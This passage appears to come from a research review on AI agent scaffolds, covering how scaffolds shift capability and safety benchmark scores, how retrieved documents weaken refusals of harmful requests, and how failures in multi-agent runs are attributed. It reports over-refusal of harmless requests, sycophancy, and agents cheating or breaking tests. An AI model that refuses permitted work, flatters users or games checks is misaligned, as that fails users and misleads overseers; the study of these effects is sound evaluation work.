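| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
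| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, or at most four tasks, while the token counts differed by a factor of about 40. The types of failure also differed by scaffold, in much the same way for both models. Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode often ran out of time.

The factor of 40 is probably too large. Goose's runs with Qwen averaged 18 turns, so its total is only about 750 tokens per turn. A scaffold normally resends the whole conversation at every turn, and Liu and Han found that the instructions and tool descriptions alone took 800 tokens in a minimal scaffold, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. Goose's total may therefore leave out much of the repeated text. Vats and Golev relied on each scaffold's own count and mention differences in counting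 as one possible cause of the gap. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, had to withdraw cost figures because the study's software had counted some repeated text twice. Liu and Han applied one price list per model to each run's tokens and found that costs differed between scaffolds by under 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another.

Unlike the other studies, Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same scaffold as a control. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and no scaffold was consistently best. Switching models changed 26%.

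There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others with one Qwen model on a larger set of tasks, and 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. A limit on response length probably caused the Qwen result. When a response reached its limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended at the limit, 33 failed.

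Scaffolds with similar pass rates can also differ in other ways. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), none of three alternative scaffolds gave any of four models a higher pass rate than mini-SWE-agent did. But GLM-5.3-Flash more often broke tests that it was supposed to leave working: in 36% to 62% of cases under the alternatives, compared with 26% under mini-SWE-agent.

### Do scaffolds explain more than models?

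*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used HAL's public results and reached a very different conclusion, that scaffolds explained more of the variation in "price-performance" than models did. In some cases, a specialist scaffold matched the accuracy of HAL's general one for about a hundredth of the cost.

Their regression starts with three quantities for each result: the accuracy A, the price of the run and the benchmark.

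log(A / (1 − A)) = constant + b × log(price) + benchmark effect

The left side stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. The benchmark effect allows for some tests being harder than others. This equation accounts for about 52% of the variation, after an adjustment for the number of terms. Gundlach and colleagues then tried adding either a separate effect for each model or a separate effect for each scaffold, and found that adding scaffold effects improved the fit more.

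The comparison favours scaffolds because HAL uses most of them on only one benchmark. The benchmark effect prevents an easy test from making its scaffold look good, as Gundlach and colleagues intended. But a scaffold that appears on one benchmark gets an effect fitted to that benchmark, while a model gets a single effect for all benchmarks. If a model is excellent at coding and poor at browsing, its effect averages the two and explains little of its performance on either.

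Stronger models often cost more, so holding price constant can hide some of the accuracy gained from a better model. The result therefore concerns accuracy at a given price and doesn't show that changing the scaffold affects accuracy more than changing the model. It also depends on the baseline scaffold, which requires the model to write Python code for every action.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found the opposite order using a more balanced grid, with three models each run under the same three scaffolds on the same 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These shares also depend on what the researchers included. For example, the model would explain little of the variation if all three models were similarly strong.

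Gundlach and colleagues' results on rankings don't depend on the regression. On GAIA, the order of models under one scaffold had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.17 with their order under another. This means two models had a (1 + 0.17) / 2, or about 58%, chance of keeping their relative order, compared with 50% if the two orders were unrelated. In Starace's Level 2 scores with all runs counted, nine of the ten pairs of models keep their order between ReAct and planner-then-executor. Starace's five models differed widely in ability, whereas HAL's list includes many models of similar ability, which a small change can reorder.

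### Why the studies disagree

One possible explanation is the type of task. GAIA involves a lot of web research, while most of the studies with small gaps tested software work. Arjmandi found that a scaffold's effect can reverse between tasks even within programming. Opus 4.8 scored 9 points worse with Anthropic's own scaffold than with a neutral one on 61 tasks in existing software projects, but 24 points better on 19 contest problems. These differences nearly cancelled out across all 80 tasks, of which it solved 48.8% with Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% with the neutral one. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, so the finding needs to be replicated.

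The rest of the evidence doesn't fit a simple division between coding and other work, though. Liu and Han tested one model on spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks and found no consistent winner. And coding scaffolds can differ greatly when the model's input is tightly limited. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two ways of managing a model's input on 169 coding tasks. When the model could take in only about 20,000 tokens at a time, the better method raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. When the limit was much higher, the two methods had close results on the same benchmark.

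Differences in tools explain more. In coding tests, an agent with a command line can do almost anything that a special editing tool would do. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, and separately its command line, Opus 5's score changed by at most one task out of 45. Web research offers fewer substitutes, so a poor browser could make an agent miss many answers. A plain loop also doesn't seem to be a handicap in itself. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a simple ReAct agent with tools suited to each family of models matched or beat the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 comparisons, allowing for statistical error. Those were coding and command-line tests, but they make it plausible that much of Opus's gap on GAIA came from ReAct's tools. Running Starace's ReAct loop with the other scaffolds' tools would test this directly. Differences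 in tools wouldn't explain why Gemini's and Haiku's results differed between two scaffolds with the same tools.

The remaining explanation is that developers train a model inside a particular scaffold, so it does worse in others. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for Claude Code's very high scores with Claude models on CORE-Bench, but stress that their data can't show it. Some models do show this effect. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a coding model, says a model trained in one scaffold can come to depend on that scaffold's format for tool calls, arrangement of past messages and cues for when to stop. Thangarajah (2026), in *DCAS*, points out that the data for fine-tuning open coding models comes almost entirely from OpenHands. According to Liu and Han, that study found losses of up to 29 points when models fine-tuned on one scaffold's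 runs were moved to another. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), removing tools that had developed alongside a small model during training lowered its score by up to 7.7 points.

The strongest commercial models don't appear to depend on their developers' scaffolds in this way. METR found no advantage from running them in Claude Code or Codex, and Liu and Han found none on the hardest tasks, where Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Developers may avoid the problem by training in many scaffolds, as KAT-Coder's do, but a model trained this way can still perform better in some scaffolds than in others. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained a small Qwen model on runs from four scaffolds. Its average score rose by less than one point, and its scores in the best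 and worst of the four scaffolds still differed by seven points. The model solved fewer than one task in ten in every scaffold, so these results may not hold for stronger models.

Training could also explain some of Starace's interactions, since nobody outside the companies knows which loops they trained their models in. For now, the tool difference is the best-supported explanation of Opus's gap. The coding results suggest that, more generally, a scaffold matters most when it fails to supply something the model needs, such as a usable browser, enough room for its input or a prompt to continue after a cut-off.

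### Choosing a scaffold for a leaderboard

A benchmark that fixes the scaffold compares models under the same conditions, but its ranking applies only to that scaffold. On Starace's Level 2 questions, GPT-5.5 would lead Gemini by seven points on a leaderboard that used only ReAct, while Gemini would lead by four points on one that used only planner-then-executor. Testing the leading models under one other scaffold takes little extra work and can show whether their ranking depends on the scaffold.

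*SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the software that runs AI models, includes such a check. Its leaderboard runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tied at 75.5%. In their developers' own products, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% (Codex) and Opus 5 scored 69.8% (Claude Code). The benchmark has only 53 tasks, so the four-point difference could easily be luck, but it shows how models that tie in a shared scaffold can score differently in their own products.

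Testing each model in the product's own scaffold shows a buyer how well the product will do the job. When the aim is to predict typical performance, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing with the scaffold that people will actually use. The evaluator should then attribute the score to the whole product and also report cost and time, since these can differ more than accuracy does.

Tests for dangerous abilities need to estimate the most a model can do, and its best score across several scaffolds gives a lower bound on that. This method makes it easy to treat models unequally. Starace notes that METR, in its original work on time horizons, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and put less effort into the others. In a fair comparison, every model gets the same scaffolds and similar tuning. Evaluators also choose the best scaffold on one set of questions and report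 its score on another, to avoid the inflation that Hu and Tang found when a loop kept its highest-scoring version.

Liu and Han recommend publishing a rerun alongside any difference between scaffolds. In one of their tests, three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other on the first run. On the second, two of them differed by 3.4 points, which would have passed as statistically significant had it been the only run. A product's score also needs a version number and a date, because popular coding scaffolds have more than two releases a day.

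## Whether safety scores survive a scaffold or a document search

Scaffolds and search tools can also change scores on safety tests, which check, for example, whether a model gives biased answers, agrees with the user too readily or refuses dangerous requests. Most published safety scores come from direct calls to the model, although many customers use the same model inside a pipeline. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and through three scaffolds, scoring 60,112 answers. Two scaffolds barely changed the average score. The third lowered it by 7.3 percentage points, at least partly because it removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Other researchers have found that many models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse when they are given documents to read.

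### Four ways to ask the same question

The models, all in their February 2026 versions, were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They answered 2,617 questions from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as a safe answer | Average score, direct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | The answer the passage supports, or "unknown" if it supports none | 90.8% |
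| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true answer rather than a common misconception | 83.5% |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Refusing 125 unsafe requests and answering 375 harmless ones | 74.5% |
| Sycophancy | 500 | An answer that doesn't simply match the user's stated views | 33.8% |

In the direct condition, the model received the question in a single call. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop like the one in Starace's GAIA experiment, but its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt's text. The second added a critic, the same model prompted to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements. The model could then revise its answer once. The third, map-reduce, follows a common pattern in business software. One call splits the task into smaller questions, separate calls known as workers answer them, and a final call, the reducer, combines the results.

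Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so a program could score them by reading the chosen letter. For XSTest and OR-Bench, a model judge (Gemini 3 Flash) classified each response as a refusal or not. Software first blinded the responses by removing traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model, so that the judge's scores wouldn't depend on the condition. Blinding could affect only the 19% of answers that the judge scored, because the program read only the letters.

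An earlier version of the study detected refusals by keyword, and the results agreed only weakly with the judge's. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings that Gringras checked. On one measure, DeepSeek dropped 14 points under keyword scoring but rose 4 points under the judge's scoring.

Gringras collected 62,808 answers and excluded 2,696. Of those excluded, 2,000 were sycophancy test answers that turned out to come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

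### Showing that a difference is small

An ordinary significance test can't show that a scaffold is harmless. If it finds no effect, the reason may be that the experiment was too small. Gringras therefore also used equivalence testing, which requires the researcher to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. The margin was 2 points, which Gringras considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. A scaffold counts as equivalent to direct calls only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lies between −2 and +2 points. ReAct and the critic scaffold passed, and even their wider 95% intervals lie inside the margin:

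| Condition | Average score | Change from direct, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The two small drops are also statistically significant, because a very large sample can detect a difference too small to matter. The map-reduce drop amounts to one extra failed answer for roughly every 14 questions.

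### How map-reduce loses the answer options

An invented question in the style of BBQ shows how this can happen. In the passage, Tom, 24, and Harold, 78, both arrive late for a meeting. The question is who had forgotten about the meeting, and the options are (A) Tom, (B) Harold and (C) not enough information. The correct answer is C.

The call that splits the task receives all of this. It might write two smaller questions, "What does the passage say about each man?" and "Who forgot the meeting?" Each worker receives only its own question, so the second worker has no list of options and may not have the passage either. It replies in a few sentences, perhaps saying that an older person is more likely to forget. The reducer then receives the original question, the three options and the workers' replies, and has to choose a letter. If the replies suggest that Harold forgot, the reducer may choose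 B, although the same model might well have chosen C in a direct call.

Gringras logged the inputs to every call in 150 map-reduce runs to find out how often the options went missing. Options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting call (some questions had none) and in 75 of the inputs to the reducer. They reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers.

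Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to take them into account, and tested five models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions:

| Model | Direct, safe answers out of 200 | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
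| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

In total, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, about 60%. Opus recovered nearly all of its lost answers, while Llama 4 recovered none. The missing options probably explain much of the loss for most of these models, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the note also changed the workers' instructions and Gringras ran this version separately from the other two.

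Two other results suggest that the harm comes from splitting the question rather than from making more calls. In a separate experiment, three workers each received the complete question and a fourth call combined their answers. This scaffold got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice questions right, the same number as direct calls. Gringras also tried a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, in which the workers see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions it lost 4 points, while Gringras's own version lost 28 with the same model. The sample is small, and the gap between the two versions amounts to 12 answers.

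### A different test or different behaviour?

A worker that receives a question without options is taking a different test. To measure how much the format matters by itself, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The results included:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
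| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Question format can change which model looks safer. On the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 42.1%. On the open-ended versions, Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 60.0%. However, a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judge scored the open-ended ones, so some of each model's gap between formats may come from the scoring. Gringras describes these gaps as differences in measurement and doesn't claim that the models' underlying safety changed.

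The format gaps make the map-reduce result harder to explain. Models scored higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA without options, so removing the options should have helped, but map-reduce lowered scores most on these two tests. Under map-reduce, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. The harm may come from losing the passage or from the reducer's attempt to turn loose text back into a letter, but Gringras's data can't show which. In an earlier summary, Gringras attributed 40–89% of the map-reduce loss to the disrupted format rather than to a real failure of alignment, but in the October 2026 version he concludes that the experiments can't divide the loss in this way.

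Anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold should expect something similar to the 7.3-point drop. But the drop doesn't show that a model becomes more prejudiced inside a scaffold, and it doesn't directly predict how a product would behave, since customers rarely attach lettered options to their requests. Still, a scaffold that can lose answer options can lose other information. If the shop's refund assistant split up a request, for example, the worker that decides the amount might never receive the rule that refunds above $200 need a human. Gringras recommends checking how many of the safety-critical instructions reach the workers, which an evaluator can do only with access to the input of every call.

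The critic scaffold lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points, apparently because it made the models so cautious that they answered "unknown" even when the passage contained the answer. Accuracy on those questions fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on questions whose passage didn't contain the answer rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The lower score, too, is easy to misread as an increase in bias.

A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Gringras built three review chains that made the same number of calls and differed only in how strongly their prompts warned about bias. Compared with direct calls, the strongest warning lowered the BBQ scores of all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22 points (Mistral). A similarly strong warning about misconceptions raised all six TruthfulQA scores, by up to 18.7 points. A critic's effect on a safety score therefore depends heavily on what its prompt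 tells it to look for. One sentence in the scaffold's prompt also accounted for much of the cheating in Vaid's teams of agents.

Some apparent safety effects come from the evaluator's software. Gringras tested ready-made agent toolkits and found a 48-point gap between two of them on questions about AI. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter, so when a response began "I can determine that", it recorded the answer as "I". Gringras found the error by reading the responses alongside their scores, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points.

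### Opposite effects behind one average

With ReAct and the critic scaffold, scores changed much more on individual benchmarks than they did on average. The table shows the change from direct calls, in points, using only questions with a valid answer in both conditions. Asterisks mark results that pass the equivalence test.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
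| TruthfulQA | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |

Only 4 of the 12 results pass. The critic scaffold passes overall because its loss on BBQ and its gains elsewhere nearly cancel. Weighted by the number of answers, its effects on BBQ, TruthfulQA, XSTest with OR-Bench, and sycophancy add up as follows:

−2.39 + 1.33 − 0.09 + 0.34 = −0.81

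Whether the critic is worth using depends on the mix of questions, since it would suit someone who cared mainly about TruthfulQA but not someone who cared mainly about BBQ.

Map-reduce raised scores on XSTest and OR-Bench, but three quarters of these requests are harmless, so a model can score higher by refusing less. Map-reduce cut the share of harmless requests that GPT-5.2 refused from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement for users. But the share of unsafe requests that Llama 4 refused also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

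The largest disagreement between models was on sycophancy. Map-reduce left the average almost unchanged, but it had very different effects on the five models:

| Model | Direct, answers that resist the user's view | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
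| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus scored 38 points higher than Llama 4 on resistance to sycophancy in direct calls, but only 2.4 points higher under map-reduce. A buyer who chose Opus for this advantage would lose nearly all of it by using the model in this scaffold.

Gringras suggests that the difference depends on what the smaller questions contain. Each sycophancy item includes a description of the user, and the splitting call sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the workers' questions. Opus copied them for half of the items, and resisted the user's view in 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4 copied them for about a quarter of the items, and resisted the user's view in 12.4% of those cases and 35.8% of the rest. Splitting the question may therefore have helped Llama 4 by hiding the user's opinion from its workers, which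 would otherwise have echoed it. However, Gringras found this pattern after the main experiment, and the items where the user's views were copied may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Why a share of 0.5% can still matter

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in the scores each factor explained. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1%, the model 1.5% and the scaffold 0.5%. It would be natural to conclude that scaffolds hardly matter, but a rough calculation shows how a serious effect can produce such a small share. The share is approximately

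variance of the scaffolds' average scores / variance of all the individual answers.

Every answer scores either 1 or 0. With an overall average of about 0.737, the variance of the individual answers is 0.737 × 0.263 = 0.194. The averages for the four conditions (0.759, 0.751, 0.750 and 0.686) have a variance of only 0.00086, which is 0.4% of 0.194 and close to the published figure. One extra failure in every 14 questions can therefore account for only about half a percent of the variance, because most of the variance is between safe and unsafe answers within each condition.

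The benchmark's share is large mostly because the four tests have very different average scores, from 33.8% on sycophancy to 90.8% on BBQ, so it doesn't show how risky any particular product is. The scaffold's share is an average over all the models and tests. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds, and a company that deploys DeepSeek in the worst one gets the lowest score, even if the average effect is small.

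The same problem affects attempts to give each model one overall safety score. Gringras estimated how reliably such a score would separate the models under different tests and scaffolds. On a scale from 0 (no reliability) to 1 (perfect), the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. An earlier summary reported zero reliability and a complete reversal of the models' rankings between benchmarks. The newer interval is too wide to support those claims or to justify basing a deployment decision on a single overall score.

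### What the experiment leaves open

Gringras presents the scaffolds as reasonable defaults rather than finished products. None could search the web or retrieve documents. Models called a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with usable logs, so most were little more than direct calls with a different prompt. The near-zero average for ReAct is therefore weak evidence about agents with real tools, especially since the largest gap in Starace's study was most likely due to differences in tools.

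Gringras also discusses a conflict of interest. Opus 4.6 wrote much of the experiment's software and was one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on Opus. But the prompts or the answer-reading software might still suit Opus in ways that are hard to detect, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Gringras recommends that another team repeat the work with software built by a different model.

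The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. Gringras did not test dangerous capabilities or deliberate deception, and says only that tests for these might be sensitive to format too.

### Harmful requests with documents attached

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents, often makes the model less safe. This can seem surprising, since a carefully chosen set of documents gives the model reliable material to work from.

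Eleven models each answered 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. A third version let the models use their own knowledge as well, and the results were almost the same. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, judged every response.

Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe responses when they were given documents. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it gave them in all 16 risk categories, up from 7.

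The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia contains some dangerous information. To check this, An and colleagues had two models look for harmful answers in the retrieved paragraphs. Only 5.3% of the sets contained one. The table shows how often six of the models gave unsafe responses:

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
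| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful documents clearly make things worse, but they are too rare to explain most of the increase. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%.

More than four fifths of the model's unsafe responses came with documents that seemed harmless. Removing every harmful page from the collection would still leave its rate of unsafe responses at about 8%, far above its rate without documents.

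Further tests suggested that Gemma-7B seemed to be an exception only because it was bad at using documents. It refused to answer 22% of a set of harmless questions, even though the paragraphs it received contained the answers. A more capable version could lose this apparent safety.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses that models gave when supplied with harmless documents. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as using an article about how to counter climate-change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In others, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite being told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training consists mostly of requests without documents, so a model asked to summarise sources may treat the topic as acceptable, but they didn't test this directly. They also found that a single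 document could change a model's behaviour and that more documents tended to make it worse.

The models received different instructions with and without documents, so some of the increase could come from being told to answer from sources. The definition of "unsafe" is broad and includes personalised financial advice, which some products are designed to provide.

The researchers also tried automatically generated attack prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3-8B alone. Most failed once the model had documents. Safety tests on the base model can therefore miss failures in the product and report others that it doesn't have.

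### Later studies of retrieval and refusals

In An and colleagues' experiment, the software always fetched documents. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could decide whether to search. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of one set of harmful requests without search and 85% with Wikipedia. It refused 75% of another set without search and 57% or 63% with web search, depending on the agent software. Prompts that told the agent to consider safety usually restored some of the refusals, but one lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate with Wikipedia from 85% to 76%.

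*SafeSearch* (2025) reports that search agents gave harmful outputs up to twice as often as the models they were built on, and that harmful outputs were more common when the agent had searched. This correlation doesn't prove that searching causes the harm, since an agent that searches was usually going to answer the request anyway.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, controlled which web page the model received. They tested eight open models on 320 harmful requests and had GPT-4o score each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance):

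| Page the model received | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| Relevant, but warns against the behaviour | 2.25 |
| Relevant, and supports the behaviour | 2.91 |

Even pages with arguments against the behaviour raised the average score, while unrelated pages did not. Nawal and colleagues think a relevant page prompts the model to use information it already has about the topic. The harmful details in the responses often didn't appear on the page, which supports this explanation.

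Six commercial models also gave more harmful responses after reading a page with warnings, but for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet the increase was less than 0.1. Filtering the open models' outputs reduced the share of harmful responses to 5.1% with a page and 3.6% without one. However, the filter also flagged 21–25% of acceptable responses, which would be a serious problem for a real product.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026) is the closest repeat of An and colleagues' work. It gave five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models gave the most harmful responses when the documents contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly answered 6% of the questions without documents and 41%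 with these documents.

The finding about harmless documents held up less well. Given documents that were on the same topic but didn't contain an answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi was slightly less safe, and only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly more harmful.

This seems to conflict with Nawal and colleagues' average, but the two studies agree on the three models they share. In both, relevant pages without harmful content had a large effect on Qwen-2.5-7B and little or none on Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. So harmless documents seem to weaken refusals in some models but not others. An and colleagues found a large effect on an older Llama model, so the version may matter too. The questions also differed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser wrote questions that have specific answers in Wikipedia but that a small model often can't answer from memory.

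None of these studies tested a leading commercial model from 2026 with retrieval. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would break the providers' terms of service and could have got them banned. Gringras tested leading models from early 2026, but without retrieval. The small changes in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in some of the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested are encouraging, but newer models may not behave the same way.

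A good refusal score without documents helps somewhat in choosing a model, since An and colleagues found that the safety ranking stayed mostly the same when they added documents. But in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer. Anyone evaluating a product with search therefore needs to repeat the refusal test with search on, using the product's own documents and filters.

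The evaluator should also record why the model refused. When given random documents, all five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* gave their fewest harmful responses, but the only reason given in many of the refusals was that the documents didn't contain the information. A model that refuses for that reason may well answer once the search finds the right page.

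## Finding which component caused a failure

Running the same harmful requests with and without documents shows how retrieval affects refusals on average, but a developer looking at one failed run needs to know what to fix in that run. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. In its first large test, language models that read the logs correctly identified the responsible agent about half the time and the exact step about one time in seven. Later methods are more accurate. Changing the suspected step and running the system again gives stronger evidence, but few outside testers can do this.

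### The Who&When experiment

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied teams of agents, each with its own role, such as browsing the web or writing code. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent built a new team for each question, and these runs lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and some ran to 130 steps.

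Each log has a label that names the responsible agent and the step of its decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors meet this test, the earliest one counts.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves and marked the 15% to 30% of labels they were unsure of. They discussed those until all three agreed, and then each checked another's work. This took 84 hours, or just under half an hour per log. The experts worked from the logs and didn't rerun the systems, so the labels are judgements about what would have happened. They also had instructions to choose the agent with the most serious mistake, which may not be the agent with the earliest decisive one.

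Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it considered wrong. In the third, a binary search, it chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error, then half of that half, until one step remained. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question:

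| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The two best figures, 53.5% and 14.2%, come from different methods, and the second is barely better than guessing. On the Magentic-One logs alone, none of the three methods found the right step more than 9% of the time, and they almost never found it on the longest logs. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, two early reasoning models, didn't consistently do better.

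The methods are more useful for narrowing a search. On the Magentic-One logs, the model that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often responsible for failures. A developer could therefore use them to decide which agent to improve, even though they are unreliable for any single run.

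### What later methods achieve

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, raised step accuracy to 50.0% on the CaptainAgent logs and 32.8% on the Magentic-One logs. Their method works backwards from the wrong final answer through the steps that supplied its information. It keeps at most four suspect steps and has a model judge whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. They also used GPT-4o, so the improvement over the 2025 results comes from the method rather than a newer model. On the Magentic-One logs, their method got two more logs right, out of 58, than the previous best method.

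Finding the cause is difficult partly because the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not all of its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the 184 cases impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with complete logs, including every prompt and the design of the system. A model that could search the log found the right step 30% of the time with all of this information and 17% of the time with outputs alone. Its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%.

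Some newer benchmarks produce much higher scores, which can be misleading. According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers of Who&When Pro inserted an error into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the wording of these errors often makes them easy to identify. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 59% of runs on one of those systems.

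Natural failures don't have such obvious wording. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both inserted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. A diagnostic tool's score on inserted errors is therefore poor evidence of how well it will diagnose a product's own failures.

### When the visible error is not the cause

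Suppose the online shop used to issue refunds on gift cards and now sends them to the customer's bank card. A customer asks for a refund, and the retrieval step returns last year's policy. The model drafts a gift-card refund. The critic compares the draft with the same outdated policy and approves it. The model then calls the payment system, which no longer handles gift cards, and gets an error.

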